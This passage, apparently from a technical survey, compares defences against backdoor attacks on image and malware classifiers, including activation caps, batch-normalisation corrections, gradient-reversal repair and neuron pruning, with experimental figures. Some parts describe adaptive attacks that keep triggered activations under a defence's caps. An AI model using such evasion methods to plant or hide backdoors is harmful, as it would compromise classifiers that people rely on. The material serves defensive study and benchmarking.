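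Zhang and colleagues may not have set up *BadActs* correctly, since it made an attack more successful in their retest, and they were proposing a competing method. But their results for film reviews with rare-word and style triggers are within a point of the original ones, so the retest can't be dismissed entirely. At the least, it shows that *BadActs* doesn't work reliably without careful setup.

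### What caps cannot stop

A trigger can work by lowering an activation instead of raising one. Suppose it switches off the frog detector, reducing its value on a frog from 6 to 0. The frog score falls, and another class may score higher. An upper limit has no effect on a value of 0. A lower limit doesn't either, because the detector is close to 0 on 90% of clean images, so the value is wrong only for this particular image.

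A trigger can also spread its effect over many neurons. In the frog example, one neuron with a weight of 2 and a shift of 6 added 12 points to the airplane score. A hundred neurons, each with a weight of 0.12 and a shift of 1, would add the same 12 points. But only 2.3% of their triggered values would exceed a cap at 3, and the cap would remove about 1% of the signal. The chessboard pattern seems to work somewhat like this. When Wang and colleagues plotted the highest activation in each channel, the pattern raised it only slightly above the level for clean images, while the BadNets patch raised it much more.

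The clean-label attacks NARCISSUS and COMBAT are also hard to stop with caps. Cheng and colleagues found that UNIT reduced attack success only from 95% to 38% for NARCISSUS and from 89% to 49% for COMBAT, while clean accuracy fell by about four points each time. None of the five other defences they tested reduced attack success more.

An attacker who controls training can keep activations under the caps. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the defence and has the defender's clean images. This attacker repeatedly estimates the caps, trains the network with them in place, and penalises any triggered activation that exceeds them. Attack success after capping was 2.5% with a weak penalty and 53% with the strongest, but the strongest penalty also lowered the undefended network's clean accuracy to 78%, which would make a buyer suspicious. The detector still held attack success to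 5.6% or less at every penalty tested.

The same approach, training the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones, works less well against *BadActs*. On film reviews, it reduced the share of triggered inputs classified correctly after the defence from 57% to 44% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 69% to 67% when it was a fixed sentence.

A cap that stops the attack still doesn't restore the neuron's normal value. In the running example, almost every triggered image ends up with a value of exactly 3, whereas the same images without the trigger would have values spread around 0. For these images, the neuron's output is still far too high and no longer depends on what the image shows. If the neuron also helps to recognise frogs or trucks, the network may avoid the attacker's label but still give the wrong answer.

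## Can a neuron's shifted distribution be corrected instead?

A correction is meant to move a triggered value back to where it would have been without the trigger. In the running example, poisoned values lie around 6 and benign values around 0, so subtracting 6 from every poisoned value restores the neuron's benign distribution. Batch normalisation (BN) already subtracts one constant and divides by another, so a defender can make this correction by changing two numbers per neuron. Li and colleagues do this in Batch Normalization Alteration (BNA), which changes the means and standard deviations in the BN layers but none of the trained weights. In a network without BN, the defender can insert extra layers to make the correction.

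### Matching the mean and the variance

Suppose a neuron's values before normalisation have mean a and standard deviation s on clean images. On the same images with the trigger, they have mean b and standard deviation s_b. The BN layer has a stored mean m and variance v. The defender wants a new pair, m* and v*, that gives triggered images the same output mean and variance as clean images had with the old pair. For the variances to match,

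$$\frac{\gamma^2 s_b^2}{v^*} = \frac{\gamma^2 s^2}{v} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v^* = \left(\frac{s_b}{s}\right)^2 v$$

and for the means to match,

$$\frac{b - m^*}{\sqrt{v^*}} = \frac{a - m}{\sqrt{v}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^* = b - \frac{s_b}{s}(a - m)$$

In the running example, the stored mean is 0.6 and the stored variance 4.24. The trigger doesn't change the spread, so v* stays at 4.24 and m* is 6 + 0.6 = 6.6. A triggered value of 6 then normalises to (6 − 6.6)/2.059 = −0.29, the same result that a benign value of 0 gives with the stored mean and variance.

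Li and colleagues derive the same result for the simple linear network in their monotonicity theorem, where s_b/s equals the ratio of the input spreads, σ_b/σ. However, they print the variance factor as σ_b/σ instead of (σ_b/σ)². This must be a misprint, because their formula for the mean is correct only with the square, and their proof uses the squared factor. The difference matters when the trigger changes the spread. If a patch reduced the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, the correct v* would be 0.17, but the printed formula would give 0.85. Using 0.85 would give the corrected outputs less than half the spread of the clean ones.

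This case also shows that matching distributions can restore the spread without restoring lost information. The correct v* stretches the differences between triggered images by a factor of five. But a filter lying almost entirely over the patch returns nearly the same value for a frog and a truck, and stretching the small remaining difference doesn't reveal which image is which.

### Why the correction can't apply to every input

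Subtracting 6 repairs a poisoned value but turns a benign 0 into −6. If γ = 1 and β = 0, the original neuron has a positive output after the ReLU for about 27% of benign images. With m* = 6.6, it would have a positive output for almost none of them, which is almost the same as pruning it. BNA corrects neurons throughout the network, so applying the correction to every image could do far more damage than pruning a few suspected neurons.

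Replacing the stored statistics with those of benign images wouldn't solve the problem either. In the example, the mean would change to 0 and the variance to 1, so a triggered value of 6 would remain 6 after normalisation, whereas the original layer reduced it to 2.6. Although the mismatch that BNP detects is evidence of poisoning, removing it doesn't necessarily weaken the trigger.

BNA therefore keeps both the original and the corrected network. The defender accepts the original network's prediction unless it is a class that a detector has flagged as an attacker's target. In that case, the defender also runs the corrected network and uses its answer. If the two networks disagree, the image probably carries the trigger. For example, if airplane is the flagged class, the corrected network may recognise a patched frog that the original calls an airplane. An ordinary frog reaches the corrected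 network only if the original mistakes it for an airplane.

### Fitting the correction without the real trigger

The two formulas require the mean and spread of triggered values, which a defender with only clean images can't measure directly. BNA uses an estimated trigger instead:

1. A detector takes every ordered pair of classes, 90 pairs on CIFAR-10, and searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign clean images of one class to the other. It flags pairs for which an unusually small change is enough.
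2. For each flagged target class, the defender estimates a trigger from clean images of all the flagged source classes and adds it to those images.
3. They run the images with and without the estimated trigger and make two histograms of each neuron's values, with bins 0.1 wide.
4. They adjust the neuron's correction until the triggered histogram is as close as possible to the clean one.

The general form of the correction is

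$$h(z) = \max\left\{\min\left\{\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma},\,\omega\right\},\,\upsilon\right\}$$

where μ shifts the values, σ rescales them, and ω and υ are upper and lower limits. Li and colleagues fit histograms because real activations are usually not Gaussian and the trigger can change their shape as well as their mean and variance.

A small change in μ usually moves no value across the edge of a bin, so an ordinary histogram gives gradient descent a gradient of zero. BNA replaces the sharp edges with steep sigmoid curves. It then minimises the total variation distance between the histograms, one layer after another, because correcting one layer changes the inputs to the next. KL divergence works about equally well.

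In the experiments, BNA adjusts fewer than 10,000 numbers in a ResNet-18. Two numbers for each of the 4,800 normalised neurons would make 9,600, so the researchers seem to have fitted only the shift and scale, not the limits.

### BNA's results

Li and colleagues compared BNA with ANP and Neural Cleanse (NC), giving each defence 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, 100 per class. NC is an earlier method that also estimates the trigger, but then fine-tunes the whole network on correctly labelled images that carry it. The table gives clean accuracy, attack success and true-label recovery as percentages. SIG's trigger is a pattern of smooth waves. The last two rows come from Li and colleagues' 2023 version.

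| Attack | BNA | NC | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets A2O | 90.3 / 1.4 / 88.4 | 88.0 / 1.3 / 85.3 | 86.4 / 4.7 / 81.8 |
| BadNets A2A | 89.5 / 1.9 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 1.5 / 86.1 | 84.9 / 12.0 / 72.1 |
| Chessboard A2O | 90.7 / 1.3 / 87.9 | 87.4 / 0.6 / 83.1 | 82.4 / 33.5 / 45.9 |
| WaNet A2O | 89.5 / 0.4 / 85.3 | 87.5 / 1.4 / 82.3 | 83.0 / 2.6 / 73.7 |
| Blended | 89.4 / 12.8 / 62.5 | 81.3 / 4.9 / 55.9 | 86.7 / 51.2 / 33.7 |
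| SIG | 87.2 / 1.6 / 33.6 | 82.3 / 14.1 / 29.8 | 82.5 / 94.5 / 3.8 |

Before any defence, clean accuracy was between 90% and 93%, and attack success was between 87% and 100%. BNA restores the true label for the most images in every row. For the patch, recovery comes within two percentage points of clean accuracy, so the network again recognises nearly every image that it could recognise without the trigger.

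The results for SIG are much weaker than the attack success rate suggests. Only 1.6% of triggered images still receive the attacker's label, but two thirds are misclassified. The wave pattern may hide some of the image's content, or the estimated trigger may differ too much from the real one. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

BNA's advantage grows when clean data are scarce. With 10 images per class and a BadNets patch, Li and colleagues measured a true-label recovery of 88.1% for BNA, 68.4% for NC and 63.2% for ANP. NC has to adjust about 11 million weights using only 100 images, which makes overfitting much more likely.

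A closer match between distributions doesn't always mean better recovery. In the BadNets tests, the average KL divergence between clean and triggered images in the second-to-last layer was 0.321 in the backdoored network, 0.029 after BNA and 0.005 after NC, yet NC recovered fewer true labels than BNA. Li and colleagues explain that NC's fine-tuning lowers the network's accuracy on clean images, so matching the clean distribution more closely doesn't help as much. This problem doesn't arise in their theorem, which assumes the weights stay fixed.

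They also tested an attack that trains the network to keep clean and triggered activations close together. BNA reduced the average total variation distance between the two from 8,067 to 2,789. Attack success fell from 99.8% to 0.7%, and the network assigned 85.0% of triggered images their true label.

### How much depends on the detector?

BNA changes a network only when the detector flags a class, so it does nothing about a backdoor the detector misses, but it also leaves a clean network unchanged if no class is flagged. ANP has no such check, and it lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-18 by 18.8 points in the same experiments.

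The researchers adjusted the detector for different attacks. They used one search method for patches and another for subtle patterns, although a real defender wouldn't know which kind of trigger to expect. The detector flags a pair when its score lies a set number of typical deviations from the median. This threshold was usually 7, but detecting WaNet required a threshold of 3.

In one all-to-all test, the detector also flagged a pair of classes that had no backdoor. The estimated trigger had a size of about 3 for the real pair and 8 for the false pair, but a single trigger that worked for both source classes needed a size of 27. Li and colleagues concluded that the two pairs didn't share a trigger and discarded the pair with the larger one. This check is sensible, but it shows that the detector's output can require interpretation.

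The tests also leave out the input-aware attack and SSBA. Their image-specific triggers are harder to reconstruct, so they would have tested BNA's main weakness.

Even when BNA flags the right target class, the two networks sometimes classify a clean image differently. For the all-to-one BadNets attack, BNA correctly flagged 98.7% of triggered images but also flagged 13.9% of clean images from the target class. That class makes up a tenth of the test set, so these false alarms can lower clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The measured loss was 0.9 points, probably because the corrected network also got some clean images right that the original network had misclassified. In an all-to-all attack, where every class is a target and every image goes through a corrected network, clean accuracy fell by as much as 4.9 points.

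### Repairing a malware classifier without estimating the trigger

PBP, Nguyen and colleagues' malware defence, uses BN statistics to choose suspect neurons and then retrains the network. It doesn't estimate a trigger or check each input during use.

The defender begins by training a new network, with the same structure and random initial weights, on their clean data. Its loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{CE} + \alpha \sum_l \Big( \lVert \mu_l - \tilde\mu_l \rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2 - \tilde\sigma_l^2 \rVert \Big)$$

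The cross-entropy L_CE trains the new network to classify software. The second part of the loss pushes each layer's means and variances, marked with a tilde, towards those of the backdoored network. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to recreate part of the backdoor, so they look for the weights that receive the largest gradients during training. By default, they treat the top 5% in each layer as suspect. Because the second part of the loss compares each neuron with the one in the same position in the other network, there is some reason to apply the list of suspect weights to the backdoored network.

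It isn't clear which statistics the method matches. Nguyen and colleagues describe matching the mean and variance stored during the poisoned training, but their printed formula compares the two networks' statistics on the same clean batch. Only the stored values contain a trace of the poisoned data. Under the printed formula, the new network would learn to imitate the backdoored one on clean inputs, and statistics from clean inputs are weaker evidence about the backdoor.

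The repair itself starts by adding random noise to the backdoored network's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data would probably lead the network back to its old solution, so PBP alternates two kinds of step. In an ordinary step, every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. In the other kind, the suspect weights move in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, M \odot \nabla L_{CE}(\theta_t)$$

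Here η is the learning rate, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and M is −1 for suspect weights and +1 for the others. For example, if a suspect weight is 2, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, an ordinary step lowers the weight to 1.95, while a reversed step would instead raise it to 2.05. If the gradient changes little between steps, the two nearly cancel. The suspect weights may therefore stay close to their noisy values while the rest of the network relearns the task without them. Reversing every step would damage normal classification too much.

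Nguyen and colleagues use a linear approximation near the starting point to prove that successive updates shrink towards zero if the learning rate is small enough. This is evidence that the training is stable, but it doesn't show that the backdoor disappears.

### PBP's results on two malware datasets

The main tests used fully connected networks and two attacks. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, the attacker protects one family of malware. On EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, the attacker tries to make any malware with the trigger look harmless. These classifiers have only two classes, so malware that doesn't receive the attacker's label receives its true label.

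With 1% of the AndroZoo training data, or 983 samples, PBP reduced attack success from between 83% and 99% to between 0.7% and 4.0%, depending on the poisoning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning left it between 80% and 100%. The following averages cover poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%:

| Clean data, share of training set | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.5% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 94.8% | 6.6% |
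| 5% | 96.4% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 5.7% |

More clean data improves accuracy but doesn't consistently reduce attack success, although Nguyen and colleagues write that PBP's overall performance improves with more data. One explanation is that a network that classifies more apps as malicious also detects more triggered malware.

The loss of accuracy matters here because about 90% of the apps are harmless, so a classifier that labelled every app harmless would be about 90% accurate. At the lowest poisoning rate, PBP with 1% of the data lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 91.3%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such losses to the repaired model flagging harmless apps as malware. If that accounts for the whole drop, the repaired model newly misclassifies about one harmless app in twelve.

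The detailed EMBER results use 10% of the training data, about 60,000 samples. Attack success fell from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while clean accuracy fell from 99% to about 96.5%. But a clean EMBER classifier already misclassifies 70% of the triggered malware as harmless, because the attacker builds the trigger from features typical of harmless programs. PBP therefore does much more than remove what the network learned from the poisoned data, since it also makes the classifier less likely to treat these features as evidence that a program is safe.

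### What PBP needs to work

Nguyen and colleagues varied PBP's main settings. Marking only 0.1% of each layer as suspect left the backdoor active, while marking 15% damaged both normal classification and the defence. Adding more noise lowered attack success, but it also lowered clean accuracy. The best weight α for matching BN statistics was 0.005.

The composition of the clean data mattered just as much, and a small clean set can be enough if it is varied. After PBP, attack success was 100% when the AndroZoo fine-tuning set contained only three malware families, but 0.6% when it contained about 30. Attack success was 49% with one malware sample for every hundred harmless ones, and 0.1% with four.

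Another 20 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning recovered 0.7 to 1.4 points of clean accuracy in the AndroZoo models. Attack success rose from 3.8% to 5.7% at the lowest poisoning rate but fell at the other three, so the backdoor didn't generally return.

These experiments support reversing the gradients on a limited group of weights, since the defence failed when the group was tiny. They don't compare the chosen group with a random one of the same size, or test the method without the BN term. It is therefore unclear how much of PBP's success comes from BN statistics and how much from adding noise and disrupting any 5% of the network.

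PBP also works on images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reduced attack success to 1.1–2.2% for BadNets and 3.4–4.9% for Blended, while clean accuracy fell by about two to three points. Feature shift tuning (FST), which pushes the final layer's weights away from their original values during fine-tuning, did better against BadNets at three of the four poisoning rates. PBP did much better against Blended in a VGG19 network with BN, leaving attack success at 5–10%, compared with 24–29% after FST.

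### Training the network to tolerate the shift

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* aims to make the network classify images correctly with or without the trigger's shift, so that it doesn't need a rule for deciding when to remove the shift. It estimates the shift as the shortest vector that, when added just before the final layer, makes the network assign every clean image to the attacker's class.

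The defender doesn't know which class that is, so the method calculates such a vector s for every class k:

$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(\hat x_i + s) \ge 0$$

for every image i and every other class j. Here x̂ᵢ is the image's vector of activations, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The published formula leaves out the classifier's bias terms. For each rival class, only the image furthest from class k matters, because a vector that moves that image far enough also moves the rest. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine, and a standard solver finds the answer.

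With only two classes, the shortest vector is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose w_k − w_j = (3, 4) and the furthest image is 10 points behind. The shortest vector is then 10 × (3, 4)/25 = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and adds 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10 points.

The method identifies the attacker's class by its unusually short vector. The cut-off is 2 standard deviations below the average for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet. A cut-off of 2 would have wrongly flagged a class in a clean Tiny-ImageNet network, where one class was 2.45 standard deviations below the average. A cut-off of 3.5 could never flag a class in CIFAR-10, because with only ten classes, none can be more than 3 standard deviations from the average.

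The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images with the loss

$$\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(g(\hat x_i + s_p), y_i\big)$$

where f is the whole network, g is its final layer, s_p is the vector for the flagged class, and β is a weight, unrelated to the shift in a BN layer. The first term preserves normal classification. The second asks the network to give the true label even when the estimated shift is present. Unlike BNA, this changes the trained weights, but the defender ends up with a single network for all inputs.

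The tests used 5% of the training data as clean images and covered six attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. On GTSRB, attack success fell from 99.0% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.9%. The BadNets patch was the hardest attack to remove on CIFAR-10, where the model still gave 10.9% of triggered images the attacker's label.

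The reconstruction method performed consistently across these datasets but wasn't always the best. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that favours solutions less sensitive to small weight changes, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 92.9% and an attack success rate of 2.0%, but it left attack success at 34.1% on GTSRB. Shared adversarial unlearning had the lowest average attack success on both datasets, at 1.1% and 0.1%, but lower clean accuracy than the reconstruction method.

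The second term of the loss aims directly at true-label recovery, but the main results don't include a measure of it. The method also assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the vectors for all the classes might shrink together, leaving no outlier to flag.

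## Is it better to prune or to constrain a neuron?

Pruning removes everything a neuron does, while a cap or a correction preserves at least part of its normal function. The choice matters most for hybrid neurons, which serve both normal classification and the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues base their case for capping on these neurons. Pruning a hybrid neuron removes useful features from the network, but keeping it unchanged leaves the backdoor in place.

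### One neuron with two functions

As an invented example, suppose a neuron has an output x of 3 on a photo of a truck and 0 on a photo of a frog, and the attacker's patch adds 6 to either value. The network computes two of its scores from x:

$$\text{truck} = b + 2x, \qquad \text{airplane} = 5\max(x-4,\,0)$$

Here b is the other evidence for a truck, which is 1 on the truck photo and −3 on the frog photo. The maximum is the output of a neuron in the next layer, which fires only when x is above 4. The truck photo also scores 4 for "automobile", and the frog photo scores 8 for "frog".

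Without the patch, the truck photo scores 7 for "truck" and gets the right label. With the patch, x rises to 9 and the photo scores 25 for "airplane" and 19 for "truck", so it gets the label "airplane". For the patched frog photo, x is 6 and "airplane" has the highest score, 10. The table shows the label each photo receives after different repairs.

| Repair | Truck | Patched truck | Patched frog |
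|---|---|---|---|
| None | truck | airplane | airplane |
| Prune the hybrid neuron | automobile | automobile | frog |
| Cap it at 4 | truck | truck | frog |
| Multiply its output by 0.6 | truck | truck | frog |
| Prune the next neuron instead | truck | truck | truck |

Pruning the hybrid neuron stops the attack but makes the network misclassify trucks as automobiles. Any cap between 1.5 and 5.5, such as 4, gives the right label in all three cases. Capping works because the patch pushes x well above the value needed to recognise a truck. If the patch raised x only to 3, the value for an ordinary truck, no cap could remove its effect without also affecting trucks.

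The cap also removes only part of the trigger's effect. On the patched frog, the lead of "frog" over "truck" still shrinks from 11 points to 3. A blurred, patched frog with a score of only 4 would therefore be classified as a truck, whereas pruning would keep it classified as a frog.

The last row shows that a hybrid neuron doesn't always rule out pruning. The neuron in the next layer serves only the backdoor, so removing it stops the attack without harming performance on clean images. But the patch still inflates the truck score, and the patched frog gets the wrong label. Attack success would be zero, so only true-label recovery would reveal the remaining damage.

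### How common are hybrid neurons?

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, looked for hybrid neurons in ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors. They removed one filter at a time (each filter produces one channel and so corresponds to one neuron) and measured the loss on clean images and the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing some filters raised both losses. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, found the same overlap.

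A rise in both losses is a lenient test for hybrid neurons, because removing almost any useful filter raises the clean loss a little. A neuron that mainly serves the backdoor can therefore still count as hybrid. A defender mainly needs to know how much accuracy they must give up to stop the attack.

Cheng and colleagues used reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which makes the network unlearn clean images, then prunes the neurons that the network doesn't need in order to relearn those images. Against a reflection backdoor, clean accuracy and attack success fell together as RNP pruned more neurons. Cheng and colleagues conclude that hybrid neurons make a substantial loss of accuracy hard to avoid, whatever threshold the defender sets.

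However, the same pattern would appear if RNP ranked the neurons badly and removed useful ones along with the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues' results make this plausible. Against their reflection backdoor, BNP needed to prune only six neurons, while ANP pruned 186 and lost far more accuracy. The two teams trained different networks, but a poor trade-off for one pruning method doesn't mean that every pruning method faces it.

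### When removal costs almost nothing

Pruning seems best when the backdoor depends on a few dedicated neurons, as the BadNets and Blended backdoors did in Zheng and colleagues' tests. A defender who finds such neurons can prune them without setting a limit on lost accuracy, estimating the trigger or running a detector on every input.

The pruned network also needs no extra computation, though a cap adds very little. UNIT's slowdown of about 2.5% is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. BNA adds more computation because some images have to go through two networks.

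Pruning can also bring a dedicated neuron closer to its normal value than a cap does. In the running example, the backdoor neuron's average output on benign images is 0.40 after the ReLU. Pruning sets the output to 0, whereas UNIT's starting cap leaves it at 2.7 on almost every triggered image. A cap is better for the hybrid neuron on a patched truck, where the normal value is 3, pruning gives 0, and the cap gives 4.

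### The cost of choosing the wrong neurons

Mistakes in identifying backdoor neurons do less harm with capping than with pruning. Pruning the frog detector by mistake removes all of its output, while a loose cap would leave most or all of its values unchanged. A backdoor neuron that EP or BNP misses also keeps its full effect, whereas UNIT caps every neuron.

Networks often have enough spare capacity to keep working when the wrong neurons are pruned. In one backdoored ResNet-18, the method of Li, Yu and Yi pruned 136 neurons in the last convolutional layer, about a quarter of the layer, including some that helped with clean images. Across six attacks, the method lowered clean accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points. Pruning a few harmless neurons may therefore reduce clean accuracy very little, unless the network depends heavily on one of them.

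UNIT avoids large mistakes but makes small changes throughout the network, and these add up. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on six clean networks:

| Clean network | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy before capping |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 95.1% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 91.9% |
| PreAct-ResNet34 on GTSRB | 1.91 | 97.1% |
| DenseNet on CIFAR-100 | 1.71 | 74.8% |
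| WideResNet on STL-10 | 0.36 | 69.8% |
| MobileNet on CIFAR-100 | 0.32 | 67.7% |

The clean ResNet-18 lost 2.83 points of accuracy, slightly more than the average loss of 2.49 points on backdoored ResNet-18s. UNIT keeps tightening its caps as long as accuracy falls by no more than two points, whether or not the network contains a backdoor. Nearly all of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from the tightening itself. A defender could set a lower limit on the loss, but the looser caps might let more attacks through.

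Pruning is better when clean data is scarce. BNP removed several backdoors with ten clean images, whereas UNIT lost almost five points of clean accuracy with 500. EP chooses neurons without clean images, but it needs the poisoned training set.

The methods are harder to compare on how well they restore true labels, because neither Zheng and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured this. In the BNA tests, correcting the neurons restored more true labels than ANP did against every attack, but it may not do better than a pruning method that removes fewer neurons.

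### Testing a defence on a clean twin

Papers usually report the harm a defence does as the difference in the backdoored network's clean accuracy before and after it. *TARE*, the 2026 comparison of defences, points out that this figure combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the damage the defence would do to any network.

To separate the two, the researchers trained a twin of each backdoored network, with the same settings and random seed but almost no poisoned data, and ran the same defence on both. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images. The researchers used a twin only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

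The table shows average losses for a BadNets backdoor in a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, over 11 pairs of networks. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Defence | Loss on backdoored network (points) | Loss on clean twin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| CLP | 1.82 | 0.74 |
| NPD | 3.46 | 2.64 |

ANP's loss on the twin is more than a third of its loss on the backdoored network. This figure makes ANP look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose its threshold using attack success on the test set, which a real defender can't measure. When they chose the threshold by a rule that didn't use attack success, the loss on the twin rose to 6.44 points.

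Fine-pruning appears not to reduce the backdoored networks' accuracy, but it lowers the twins' accuracy by about one point. The backdoored networks started at 91.64% and the twins at 93.71%. After pruning and then retraining on clean images, they reached 91.86% and 92.66% respectively. Retraining therefore made up for some of the backdoored networks' lower starting accuracy, and this gain hid the damage from pruning.

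The training schedule can have a similar effect. BackdoorBench's WaNet networks and their twins start with unusually low accuracy because their learning rate never falls. Fine-pruning raised the twin's accuracy by 1.68 points. With only the schedule changed, fine-pruning lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.86 points. Making the opposite change to the BadNets networks turned fine-pruning's loss of 1.05 points into a gain of 1.95. ANP, which doesn't retrain the weights, still lowered the WaNet twins' accuracy by 1.78 points under the original schedule.

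In these results, much of ANP's accuracy loss occurs without a backdoor, so removing hybrid neurons can't explain all of it. Fine-pruning's figures are an even poorer measure of pruning's effect, because they include retraining. But *TARE* doesn't overturn rankings of defences tested on the same backdoored network, since they all start from the same accuracy, so UNIT still leads ANP in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Accuracy losses are misleading mainly when compared across attacks or papers.

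A defender who can't tell which networks have backdoors should care about both columns. If a share p of the networks they receive are backdoored, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{backdoored}}$$

With p = 5%, this is about 2.7 points for ANP and 1.0 for fine-pruning, so the loss on clean networks matters far more.

EP and BNP did not run in the researchers' copy of BackdoorBench. The closest substitute is CLP, which uses the same kind of cut-off within each layer. With CLP, the twins lost only about 1 point on average across the attacks, which suggests that such a cut-off does limited damage to clean networks. However, CLP left most of the backdoors active.

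*TARE* didn't test activation caps, but NPD is a constraining method. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it adds a layer near the end of the network that rescales each channel. On three of the twins, NPD made the trigger start working, with success rates of 64% to 99%. The few poisoned images may have left a faint response that NPD strengthened.

Results also vary widely among pruning methods. RNP left 23 of 60 twins within a point of their original accuracy but lowered the accuracy of others by as much as 74 points. The choice of method and threshold can therefore matter much more than whether the method prunes or constrains neurons.

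### Has anyone compared them directly?

The pruning methods are ANP and fine-pruning in Cheng and colleagues' main comparison, and ANP in the BNA tests. UNIT stops attacks much better than either. Average attack success was 3.2% after UNIT, 20.2% after fine-pruning and 27.3% after ANP, and UNIT's clean accuracy was also slightly higher. Its advantage was largest against the reflection backdoor, where attack success was 6.6% after UNIT, 84.5% after fine-pruning and 93.3% after ANP.

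BNP also left an attack success rate of about 6.5% in Zheng and colleagues' test of a reflection backdoor. It lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with almost two points for UNIT, and used a fifth as many clean images. A better pruning method may therefore do as well as capping on the attack that seems to show most clearly why capping is needed.

However, these figures come from separate networks, and ANP's results show that such comparisons can be unreliable. The table gives attack success after ANP in three papers, all of which used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate.

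| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Li, Jiang and Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.5% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| CLA | 11.8% | 18.2% | 5.5% |
| WaNet | 0.5% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Blended | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0.9% |
| Reflection | 27.0% | 93.3% | not tested |
| Input-aware | 10.6% | 5.5% | 1.5% |

The 66-point difference for the reflection attack is larger than most gaps between competing methods. Cheng and colleagues even gave ANP five times as many clean images as Zheng and colleagues did. Differences in the networks, triggers or ANP settings could be responsible.

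Settings alone may change a defence's results a great deal. The two 2024 papers by Li's team list the same accuracy and attack success for their undefended WaNet networks, but one reports 8.9% attack success after ANP and the other 4.8%.

The appendix to Cheng and colleagues' paper adds results for CLP and RNP but not for EP or BNP. Against an Instagram-style filter, the attack success rate was 48.1% after CLP, 14.5% after RNP and 5.0% after UNIT. CLP and BNP come from the same researchers and use the same cut-off rule, but CLP uses only the weights, so its failure doesn't show that BNP would fail too.

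The 2024 survey by Dunnett and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. It runs BNP and the learned caps of MM-BD on the same backdoored networks, using 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and measures accuracy, attack success and true-label recovery. MM-BD's poor results are weak evidence against capping in general, because MM-BD is older than UNIT and its penalty ignores differences in scale between layers. The survey does not include EP, UNIT or BNA.

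### Designs in between

Some newer methods still prune but account for hybrid neurons. Li, Jiang and Yi's magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP) assumes that a filter's weights can serve both the clean and backdoor tasks. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that the network doesn't need, so the magnitude of a filter's weights should reflect its total contribution to both tasks. A backdoor or hybrid filter should therefore have larger weights than its contribution to clean accuracy would explain.

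MNP first trains a copy of the network to do worse on clean images, which shrinks the clean filters and makes the backdoor ones easier to find. It then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each filter in the copy, using a loss that favours removing large filters that contribute little to clean accuracy. It also learns a mask between 1 and 2 on the original network, which gives higher values to filters that are important for clean images. MNP adds the two masks and prunes the 30 filters with the lowest totals in each network.

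With 500 clean images, MNP reduced average attack success to 4.0% over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Average clean accuracy, calculated from the individual results, fell from 92.9% to 92.2%. (The paper's printed average before the defence, 94.4%, doesn't match those results.) MNP keeps a hybrid filter if it matters enough for clean images, so the filter's response to the trigger stays too. This may be one reason why attack success was still 20.4% for DFST and 9.7% for LIRA, which learns a faint perturbation for each image. UNIT reduced attack success to 4.0% for DFST and 0.6% for LIRA, but it had five times as much clean data.

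Li, Yu and Yi's optimized neuron pruning (ONP) instead learns by trial and error which neurons to remove. A reinforcement-learning agent removes several neurons at a time and receives a reward based on the change in loss on clean images and on images with an estimated trigger. It measures each change with the earlier removals still in place, so it can find neurons that matter only in combination. The agent also uses a graph that links neurons with similar connections to the previous layer, because the researchers found that backdoor neurons tend to connect to each other.

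ONP lowered average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 1.3% with an estimated trigger and 0.6% with the real one, so its results depend partly on how well the defender can estimate the trigger. Pruning with EP or BNP doesn't require this estimate. ONP took about six and a half minutes, compared with 45 seconds for ANP and one second for CLP.

Dunnett and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper on invertible masks and exempt shared neurons from pruning. Their method learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for every neuron, a and s. The mask multiplies the neuron's output by

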